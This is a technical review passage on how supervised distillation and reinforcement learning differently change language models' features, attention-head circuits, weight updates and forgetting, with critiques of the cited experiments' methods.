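In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the matched one described earlier. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with SFT on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and the other with GRPO, using eight answers per problem and a reward for matching the reference answer. They later repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

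Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder to compare each copy with the base model at the middle layer, using 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning and 200 million of general text. After either kind of training, the copy shared most of its features with the base model. SFT also produced a substantial number of features with an NRN above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and a smaller group near 0, which suggests that some of the base model's features had been lost. RL produced very few features near 0 or 1. The paper plots the distributions but doesn't give counts for the features at these extremes.

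Separate crosscoders learn different dictionaries, so a feature in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Shi and colleagues therefore trained another crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. In this crosscoder, a fully shared feature scores one third for each model. Many features again scored high only for the SFT model, and far fewer did so only for the RL model.

This is the most direct evidence that imitation adds features and RL mostly doesn't, but several choices in the experiment could have exaggerated the contrast. The crosscoders used the length penalty, not BatchTopK. If SFT strengthened many existing features, shrinkage would make some of them look new, and RL would show less of this simply because it changed feature strengths less. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, which may have damaged the model.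 Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL. The reasoning text used to train the crosscoders came from R1, which probably writes more like the SFT copy's teacher than like the RL copy. A gap in mathematical ability is unlikely to explain the difference in features, because the two copies had similar scores on MATH-500 (69.2% and 71.4%).

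The contrast appeared in all three base models, so it probably isn't specific to one of them. But we won't know how large it is until someone repeats the comparison with BatchTopK and latent scaling, and with gentler SFT.

Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most specific features at five points during training. Under SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on, whereas under RL the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end. They conclude that RL keeps reorganizing the model's features. But the changes could also arise because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder. If the RL copy had few specific features, its top 50 would mostly be shared features that happened to score slightly above the rest, and these would differ with each newly trained crosscoder.

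Their causal experiment covers only RL. They took five tests outside mathematics, collected questions that the RL copy answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the RL copy on those questions. They found 50 features common to all five tests in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the RL copies made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

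Shi and colleagues infer that the base models already had the relevant circuitry and lacked only a signal to activate it. The amplification results only weakly support this. On a four-option question that the base model got wrong, a random answer has a 25% chance of being right, and several of the gains are no larger than that. On PIQA, an additional test with two options per question, any change to a wrong answer corrects it. The experiment needed a control that amplifies randomly chosen features by the same amount, but the paper reports none. Shi and colleagues also didn't run a matching test of the SFT features, so we don't know whether the many features specific to the SFT copies help them solve problems.

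### What the distinctive features of distilled models do

Baek and Tegmark studied distilled models but not reinforcement-learned ones. They trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B R1-Distill-Qwen models and their bases. Among the 100 features most specific to each distilled model, they found some that fire when the model questions its own reasoning and others when it checks a result.

To test whether such features matter, they switched off features that often fired on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But". The distilled models became much less likely to write those words, while the base models hardly changed. Part of that difference follows from the method, because they switched off only features with an NRN above 0.5. By definition, those features contribute more to the distilled model's activations, so switching them off removes more from that model.

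Steering gives better evidence. Adding one feature's direction made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?". Adding another's made it solve a number sequence quickly, when before it had doubted an answer it had already found. These directions clearly affect how long the model reasons, but a few examples aren't enough to tell whether they affect the quality of its reasoning.

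The average NRN was highest for the 14B model, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger distilled models have more features of their own. But R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started from a general model, while the two smaller models started from ones specialized in mathematics, so the difference in starting models could also explain the result.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at what happens just before R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes "wait". Switching off each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features in turn would take a separate run of the model every time. They used a linear estimate instead:

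$$\hat{m}_j = f_j \,\left(d_j \cdot \nabla_a M\right)$$

M is the probability that the next token is some form of "wait", and the gradient ∇M shows how that probability responds to small changes in the activation. If a feature has strength 2 and moving one unit along its direction would raise the probability by 0.03, its score is the product, 0.06. The researchers averaged these scores over 620 chains of thought, each cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

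The promoting features mainly fired on "wait" and "But", and strong steering with them often produced only "WaitWaitWait". The suppressing features were more varied. In one problem about prime numbers, steering with them made the model return to its first approach, recall irrelevant facts, or finish and answer. The model had originally solved 81 of 100 MATH-500 problems. Three suppressing features left accuracy between 79% and 84% but made the answers 21% to 39% longer. The one promoting feature tested cut accuracy to 61%.

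Features that only the distilled model had were more common in the suppressing group than in the promoting group. The crosscoder used the length penalty, and the researchers warn against relying heavily on this classification.

A feature can also respond to the vocabulary of reasoning without tracking the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using several models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They chose the 100 features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder that best separated reasoning from web text. Then they took a few of the words most associated with each feature and inserted them into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the dataset, 59 or 77 of the 100 features became more active, and 25 or 46 did so strongly. For 40 cases that had not responded, a language model wrote non-reasoning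 text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

Their standard is strict because it requires a single feature to track reasoning regardless of wording, and a model might well use many features to do this. Still, the result suggests a modest interpretation of the SFT tail. R1's students write "wait" and "alternatively" far more than zero-RL models from the same base do, so some of the students' distinctive features may exist mainly to produce or recognize that style.

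RL may strengthen a different kind of feature. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) links the features that RL strengthens to the prompt, and contrasts them with features tied to the flow of the written argument, which earlier work found in already trained models. If this is right, a search that starts from words like "wait" would miss much of what RL changes.

### A direction without the machinery that uses it

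Ward and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the distilled model backtrack but not the base model. This is consistent with the idea that distillation adds mechanisms, because a model can have a direction without the mechanism that uses it. To obtain the direction, they had R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 prompts, used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked, and ran the same text through both models, so the base model was processing reasoning it hadn't written. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

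The vectors steered best when Ward and colleagues computed them from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At layer 10, the base model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". It seems to represent some condition that comes before backtracking, perhaps doubt about the last step. Such a representation helps a base model predict what a human writer will say next.

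The direction has an effect only if later layers respond to it. In simplified form, a later component responds to an activation h by computing w · h, where w is its weight vector. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes that response by α(w · v). If w is perpendicular to v in the base model, w · v is zero and steering along v doesn't affect this component at any strength. If fine-tuning changes w so that w · v is 0.5, steering with the same v changes the response by 0.5α. A crosscoder trained at the layer of v would classify the direction as shared, with an NRN near 0.5, but would not detect the new connection.

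Baek and Tegmark found signs of unused directions in Qwen too. Some features specific to the base models fired in reasoning contexts, but steering with them didn't make the base models correct themselves more. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, that point in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent these concepts similarly but use them in different contexts.

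Ward and colleagues and Troitskii and colleagues studied the same two models at different depths. The shared direction is most effective around layer 10, and the features apparently specific to the distilled model appeared after layer 15. Distillation may have trained the layers in between to turn an existing signal into new features, which would make both accounts partly right. This is a guess, because the length penalty could have produced those features.

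The direction also only partly explains backtracking. It is often active where the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent where it does, and adding random noise to the activations also makes the model write "wait" more often. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals the distilled model combines. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", but at their strongest steering, GPT-4o classified fewer than half of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking.

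They didn't test an RL-trained model. An RL-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B would start with the same direction, and training might connect it to backtracking, connect a different one, or connect none. If RL works mainly by making such connections, it could change a model's behaviour a lot while adding almost no new features for a crosscoder to find. The small RL tail in Shi and colleagues' results is therefore evidence that RL adds few representations, but it doesn't show how much RL changes the circuits that use a model's representations.

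## Do attention heads and weights change differently?

If RL mostly connects representations that a base model already has, its changes should appear in the parts of the network that make those connections. Researchers have compared how SFT and RL change attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and the weights of the whole model. SFT seems to change both more, but the evidence on heads is limited, and much of the difference in weights comes from number formats and learning rates.

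### How to find a circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every token, a head assigns an attention weight to each token so far, uses these weights to average information from those tokens, and adds the result to the activation at the current position. In a long solution, one head might copy the value of x from the line where the model worked it out. Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes each token separately.

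In this research, a circuit is a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge from u to v means that u's output is part of the input to a later component, v. To test an edge, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, which brings out the behaviour, and on a corrupted one, which doesn't. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt, replacing only that edge's value with its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the output changes.

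Edge attribution patching avoids a separate run for every edge by estimating the effects from gradients, much as Troitskii and colleagues did for features. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use a version that averages the gradient over m points between the corrupted input and the clean one:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z_u') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}\right|_{k/m}$$

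Here z_u and z_u' are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions at each point are from its predictions on the clean prompt. The score averages gradients over these points because L is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is zero and using it alone would give every edge a score of zero.

Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, removed the weaker ones among them, and took the remaining heads as the circuit.

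### Lasting heads and passing ones

They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same public collection of mathematics problems, OpenR1-Math-220k. One copy learned from written solutions through SFT, and another through GRPO with 16 answers per problem. Every 100 training steps, they traced each copy's circuit on AIME problems. They counted a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

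The baseline circuit had 56 attention heads. Park and colleagues list 34 new heads for SFT and 19 for GRPO, compared with 32 for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. New heads accumulated under SFT, with about half appearing by step 100 and most lasting to the end of training. Under GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the accuracy reward, and early ones often dropped out. Park and colleagues conclude that SFT steadily builds new pathways, while GRPO adds heads provisionally and keeps those that help the model earn reward. Hu and colleagues cite this work as a mechanistic explanation of why SFT widens the range of solutions a model finds and RL narrows it.

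The prompts make the comparison hard to interpret. For a trained model, the clean prompt contained the opening of a reasoning model's answer ("Okay, so I have this problem") and the corrupted prompt contained the opening of a baseline answer ("To determine the molecular"). For the baseline model, the two were reversed. Because the prompts changed along with the weights, a head that merely responds to a conversational opening could count as new. The prompts could also exaggerate the contrast between SFT and GRPO, because the clean and corrupted prompts probably differ less for GRPO. In the paper's sample answers, the SFT model produces a conversational monologue like R1's, while the GRPO model sets out numbered equations much as the baseline does.

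Other results in the same paper show how much the prompt matters. Qwen3-8B used many more heads with its thinking mode off than on, although the weights were identical. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's circuit also became more complex when the researchers left out the marker that opens its reasoning. A better test would run the baseline and both trained copies on the same pair of prompts.

The learning rate was also 40 times higher for SFT (0.00004) than for GRPO (0.000001), so the SFT copy may have gained more heads because each update was larger. But when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they used an even lower rate for GRPO, and many new heads still appeared after step 500, in a pattern closer to that of SFT. They suspect that a base model that is weaker at mathematics needs broader changes. The contrast between GRPO's few temporary heads and SFT's many lasting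 ones is clear in only one of the two models they trained.

### Do the new heads matter?

Park and colleagues switched off five to ten heads at a time in DeepSeek's distilled models. In the table, "new heads" appear only in the distilled model's circuit and "baseline heads" only in the baseline's. GPQA tests graduate-level science. All scores are percentages.

| Distilled model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
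|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Baseline heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Baseline heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's fall from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 is a difference of one problem, and its larger fall on AIME 2025 is a difference of three. On GPQA and AMC, its score fell more when the researchers switched off baseline heads than when they switched off the new ones. The 7B model solved four more AIME 2024 problems with either its new heads or its baseline heads switched off. These results don't show that the new heads are especially important for reasoning.

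Switching off about ten of the heads that emerged under SFT had a larger effect, cutting accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 to nearly zero. But the starting scores listed (13.3%, 38.5% and 56.0%) are those of the baseline model before SFT. If the researchers switched off the heads in that model, these heads were already essential before SFT, and SFT only brought them into the measured circuit.

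Setting a head's output to zero, called zero ablation, is also a crude test. Suppose a head always writes a value near 5, varying by 1 either way depending on the problem, and later layers depend on the 5. Zero ablation removes the 5 along with the variation, which can break the model even if the head does nothing specific to reasoning. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the 1.5B distilled model scored zero on all four tests. Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the output with its average, here 5. In a small trial on AMC, mean-ablating five new heads lowered the score from about 60% to about 50%, as did mean-ablating five baseline heads. Park and colleagues consider mean ablation unsuited to such varied prompts, and claim only that large drops under zero ablation show what happens when the heads are removed completely.

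They also amplified and weakened attention heads in the baseline model, choosing heads that had emerged when they trained it with GRPO on GSM8K. Amplifying the heads by 30% raised the MATH-500 score from 56.0% to 60.2%, and halving them raised it to 63.0%. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If the heads simply contributed a useful reasoning skill, amplifying and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

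### How much of the old circuit survives

Training can also remove heads from a circuit that the model already had. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it on science questions. They found circuits by learning a mask value m_h between 0 and 1 for each head:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

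Here a_h^base is the head's output on the original question and a_h^source is its output on an altered version. Suppose the alteration moves the correct option from B to C. If replacing certain heads' original outputs with those from the altered version makes the model answer C, those heads carry the information that determines its choice. Training adjusts the mask to make the model give the new answer, with a penalty on the number of heads used.

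The original model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. The RL model kept about 68% of those heads in its circuit, and the SFT model kept about 52%. Some overlap would occur by chance, because each circuit contains around half of all the heads. A random set the size of the SFT model's circuit (about 265 heads, or 46% of the total) would include about 46% of the original circuit. For a set the size of the RL model's circuit, the figure would be about 51%. SFT's overlap is therefore only six percentage points above chance, while RL's is 17 points above.

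SFT may have rearranged the circuit almost completely, or the mask may give unstable results when a model has many interchangeable heads. Repeating the search on the original model with different random seeds would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started the RL model from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL. If their measurements are reliable, RL restored part of a circuit that SFT had disrupted. A distilled model might therefore show damage that later RL repairs, which would be a reason for caution about using it to study a model trained with both SFT and RL. But the evidence comes from one model and one task.

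The RL model's output probabilities had moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's had. This is less surprising given the training order, because the RL model's distance from the original includes the changes from both SFT and RL. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found the reverse in a controlled comparison using Qwen2.5-32B, where SFT substantially changed the next-token probabilities at many more positions than RL did. The result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues still shows that a model's outputs can move further from the original's while its measured circuit becomes more like the original's.

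### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. RL and related preference-training methods left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, including 86.0% in R1-Zero. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

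Whether a weight counts as "unchanged" depends on how a computer stores it, so this may not be a basic difference between the two methods. Most of this training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Changing the stored value would therefore take about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, but only about two at the 0.00004 that Park and colleagues used for SFT.

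Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, confirmed that this happens in practice. At each RL step, about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Training software normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in that copy stayed the same after an update in a GRPO run.

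In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the sparsity matters by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but their weight updates were no longer sparse. So RL can work without leaving most weights unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues' method of counting changes was also unreliable, because it treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This can hide real changes in very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that scales with the size of the weight and still found a large difference between SFT and RL, including in models that share a base.

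| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (DeepScaleR-1.5B) | 53.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (ProRL) | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B base | GRPO | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-14B base | SFT | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B base | GRPO | 68.3 |

Rounding affects SFT models too, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Rounding hides small changes, and RL makes more of them, partly because developers use lower learning rates to keep RL stable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

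Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates used to train the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median was 0.000005 for SFT and a tenth of that for RL and preference training. They then ran a controlled distillation experiment, training small students for 150 steps on text written by either the student or the teacher. At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85% and 90% of the weights stayed within a millionth of their starting values, compared with 52% to 60% at 0.00005. Whether the text came from the student or the teacher made little difference to these percentages.

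A distilled model can therefore have updates about as sparse as those first reported for RL. But this experiment didn't include RL, and learning rate doesn't explain update sparsity in all the released models. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had dense updates after SFT at a rate of 0.000002, while a Mistral model trained on preference data at four times that rate kept 76.9% of its weights unchanged. The number of training steps may account for some of that difference. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. As evidence, they report that SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged.

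### What a small change can do

Changing a few weights can affect everything a layer does. In a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, changing only the diagonal alters 1,000 of the million entries, or 0.1%, but it can change the output for every possible input. Such an update is sparse but full-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's updates were also almost full-rank, with ranks above 99% of the maximum in the four models they list.

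Small weight changes can also add up if they shift a component's response in the same direction. Suppose a component responds to an activation with 4,096 entries, each of size 1, and training changes each of its 4,096 weights by 0.0001. The response shifts by about 0.41 if every change has the same sign as the matching entry, but typically by only about 0.006 if the signs are random. RL could therefore make weight changes that each look negligible but together connect an existing direction to a behaviour such as backtracking.

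Conversely, many of the changes that SFT makes may have little effect. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) trained models with SFT and RL at the same learning rate and on the same amount of data, then discarded part of each update. In one comparison, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for the SFT model and 4.23 points for the RL model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Because SFT weights every token alike, the model has to store incidental wording along with the useful steps. RL's sparser reward depends only on success, so a far smaller update can store what the model learns.

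The size of the weight change is also a poor predictor of side effects. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that measures of total weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in how much a network forgot. How far the network's output probabilities had shifted from those of the original model was a much better predictor.

The location of the changes may be more informative than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of these models in one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either model had changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. RL also tended to avoid each matrix's principal directions, which are the directions the matrix amplifies most, whereas SFT rotated them. But the overlap disappeared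 when they rotated the base model's internal coordinates before training, which didn't change its behaviour. So which weights RL changes depends partly on how the network encodes a function, not just on the function itself.

Even two models trained with RL can differ in how their weights change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared such models' updates layer by layer, found them almost perpendicular, and concluded that separate RL runs strengthen different circuits for the same task. The models could still compute the same thing in different ways, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But if the weight changes from one RL run don't predict those from another, a mismatch between a distilled model's changes and an RL-trained model's can't by itself show that the two reason differently.

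## Does the difference come from the reward or from whose text the model learns?

Most comparisons of distilled and RL-trained models change both the training signal and the source of the text. DeepSeek's students learned by imitating text that another model wrote, while an RL-trained model learns from a reward on text it writes itself. A difference in forgetting, features or weights could come from either change, so researchers have started to train models with the other combinations. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, treats the source of the text and the source of the signal as separate choices, which gives four kinds of training.

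| | Signal: a teacher's choice of tokens | Signal: whether the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fixed before training** | Off-policy SFT (R1-Distill) | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (SFT on the starting model's own correct answers) |
| **Text written by the current model** | On-policy distillation (part of Qwen3-8B's training) | GRPO (R1-Zero) |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't quite fit its cell, because the model wrote the text before training began and might no longer write anything similar after a few hundred updates. If a developer collects new answers at every step, the method becomes a simple form of RL. The first cell isn't pure either, because DeepSeek removed wrong solutions from its distillation data.

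### How on-policy distillation scores a token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher then computes how probable it finds each token. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, give the common form of the objective, in which the token at position t earns the reward

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

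Here π_T is the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. Suppose the student writes "Wait" where it gave that word a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.5. The reward is ln 10, about 2.3, and training makes "Wait" more likely there. If the student's probability was 0.4 and the teacher's is 0.1, the reward is about −1.4 and training makes the word less likely. The reward does not depend on whether the final answer is right. On average, r_t equals minus the KL divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's, so training moves the student's predictions closer to the teacher's on text the student produces.

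In DeepSeekMath's common formula, r_t takes the place of SFT's constant 1 and GRPO's advantage, and it differs from token to token.

This feedback is as dense as SFT's, with one number per token, so density could also explain differences between the methods, though it seems to matter less than one would expect. Liu and colleagues trained nine student-teacher pairs of Qwen3 models on mathematics and kept the reward for only one token in each answer. Training on even a randomly chosen token improved the student. Training on the one or two tokens with the most extreme rewards usually matched or beat training on all of them. Some of the best students ended up further from the teacher in KL divergence than they started, so the gains can't come only from copying the teacher more closely.

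### What fresh text preserves

The source of the text affects forgetting most clearly. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT and GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without penalizing divergence from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as RL improved performance on the new task, but they fell under SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. The SFT solutions for mathematics came from R1, the same teacher that DeepSeek's students learned from.

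Models forgot more when training had moved their predictions on the new task further from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. This shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small network that classified digits as odd or even.

The researchers also used the small network to test directly whether imitation causes forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so they could choose among several correct labels. When they chose the ones closest to the network's starting predictions, SFT caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. Imitation therefore doesn't cause more forgetting than RL if the text stays close to what the model would have produced.

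Shenfeld and colleagues tried two further methods on the science questions to find out which part of RL keeps a model close to its starting point. One trained only on the current model's correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other trained on fixed text, with another model's wrong answers as negative examples, and behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own current text, not from learning from wrong answers.

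Suppose, for example, that a model answers a problem wrongly 60% of the time, solves it by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time. Training it on only its correct answers would move it to 75% algebra and 25% geometry. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, about 0.92. Training it on a teacher that always uses geometry would move it to 100% geometry, which is no more accurate but has a divergence of about 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a model on its own correct answers converges to the nearest perfect solution, under assumptions that neural networks meet only approximately. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's Razor.

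Activations showed a similar contrast. The researchers measured how each model arranges random Wikipedia paragraphs relative to one another in activation space, then compared that arrangement with the starting model's on a scale where 1 means no change. The RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, though their accuracy on the new task was similar. SFT had changed how the model represents text unrelated to its training much more than RL had.

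Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, separated the components of RL further and also tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the reward directly, without comparing each answer with others in a group. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Countdown, in percentage points.

| Training | Gain on Countdown | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
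| SFT on a 70B model's correct answers | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Both RL methods preserved the other abilities, but GRPO learned far more. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Fresh text therefore seems to explain why the models forgot little, and the way the algorithm uses the reward explains much of the gain.

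The text does have to come from a recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused considerable forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar result for training models to reason more briefly. Resampling from the current model shortened answers and preserved accuracy, whereas training on a fixed dataset shortened them less and reduced accuracy.

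KL divergence isn't a complete explanation, though. Chen and colleagues found that its link with forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and the RL model that Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied kept more of its original circuit despite the larger divergence. Training intensity also matters. In Nie's small study of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a mild SFT run raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no loss elsewhere. Five passes at a high learning rate lowered GSM8K accuracy to 42.0% and cut the average score on two other tests by about a sixth.

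Nie then used that damaged model as the teacher for on-policy distillation, and the student scored higher than the teacher on all three tests. The student's scores (46.6%, 27.5% and 43.0%) were close to those of the undamaged base model (44.8%, 30.0% and 43.6%). The teacher's and student's text had drifted almost equally far from the base model's, so the size of the drift can't explain why the student kept more of its abilities. Nie's explanation is that the teacher guided the student on text the student had written, so the student didn't take on all of the teacher's failures.

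### What the reward adds

If the difference came entirely from fresh text, a model could learn just as much from its own correct answers without GRPO's objective. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested a weaker version of this idea, with text sampled once from the base model. The synthetic task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a single result, such as the median. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO both started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same problems and answer checker. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per problem and kept the correct ones. GRPO drew eight answers at a time from the current model over 300 steps.

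| Training problems | Base model (%) | Rejection sampling (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 67.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 67.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO did better than rejection sampling in every comparison, even though Chaudhry tuned only rejection sampling, with 27 runs. The two methods also used the same number of sampled answers on the first two problem sets. GRPO still led when Chaudhry counted all of its cut-off test answers as wrong and all of rejection sampling's as right.

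Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard test problems. The base model solved 29% of these, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. This makes sense because only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that rejection sampling kept from the mixed set were for hard problems, which the base model seldom solved. A problem contributes nothing to GRPO's updates once all eight answers to it are right, so the updates shift towards harder problems as training goes on.

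Chaudhry had predicted that removing the always-solved and never-solved problems would give rejection sampling most of GRPO's advantage, but removing them didn't help. Sampling in three rounds, each from the latest model, recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point advantage. The rest could come from learning from wrong answers, comparing answers within a group, a higher learning rate, or taking new samples 300 times instead of three. Earlier studies that Chaudhry cites found that filtered fine-tuning comes close to GRPO when it resamples at every iteration, so using fresh samples may explain more of the gap than the 30% measured here. The experiment can't settle this because it used only one artificial task and one base model.

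It does agree with the experiment by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in which a base model learned far more from an RL-trained model's solutions than from its own. Together, these results suggest that the reward matters mostly while the model is finding better solutions. Once those solutions exist, another model can get much of the benefit by imitating them.

### Inside students of on-policy distillation

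In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu and colleagues looked for the effects of on-policy distillation on a model's features. They trained three copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each with a different teacher, for one pass over about 17,000 mathematics problems. The training used no reward for correct answers. Before this training, the model averaged 41.6% on three mathematics contests.

| Teacher | Difference from the student | Student afterwards (%) | Teacher (%) | Gap closed (%) |
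|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | The same model after RL | 56.6 | 60.5 | 80 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Larger, and trained with RL | 49.4 | 71.1 | 26 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Larger | 43.5 | 62.0 | 9 |

For each teacher, Yu and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. A crosscoder produces a single list of feature strengths for all three, so the list alone can't show which version of the student made a feature fire. They therefore took one reading with the untrained student in both student inputs and another with the trained student in both, leaving the teacher's input unchanged. Any feature that switched on or off between the two readings did so because the student had changed.

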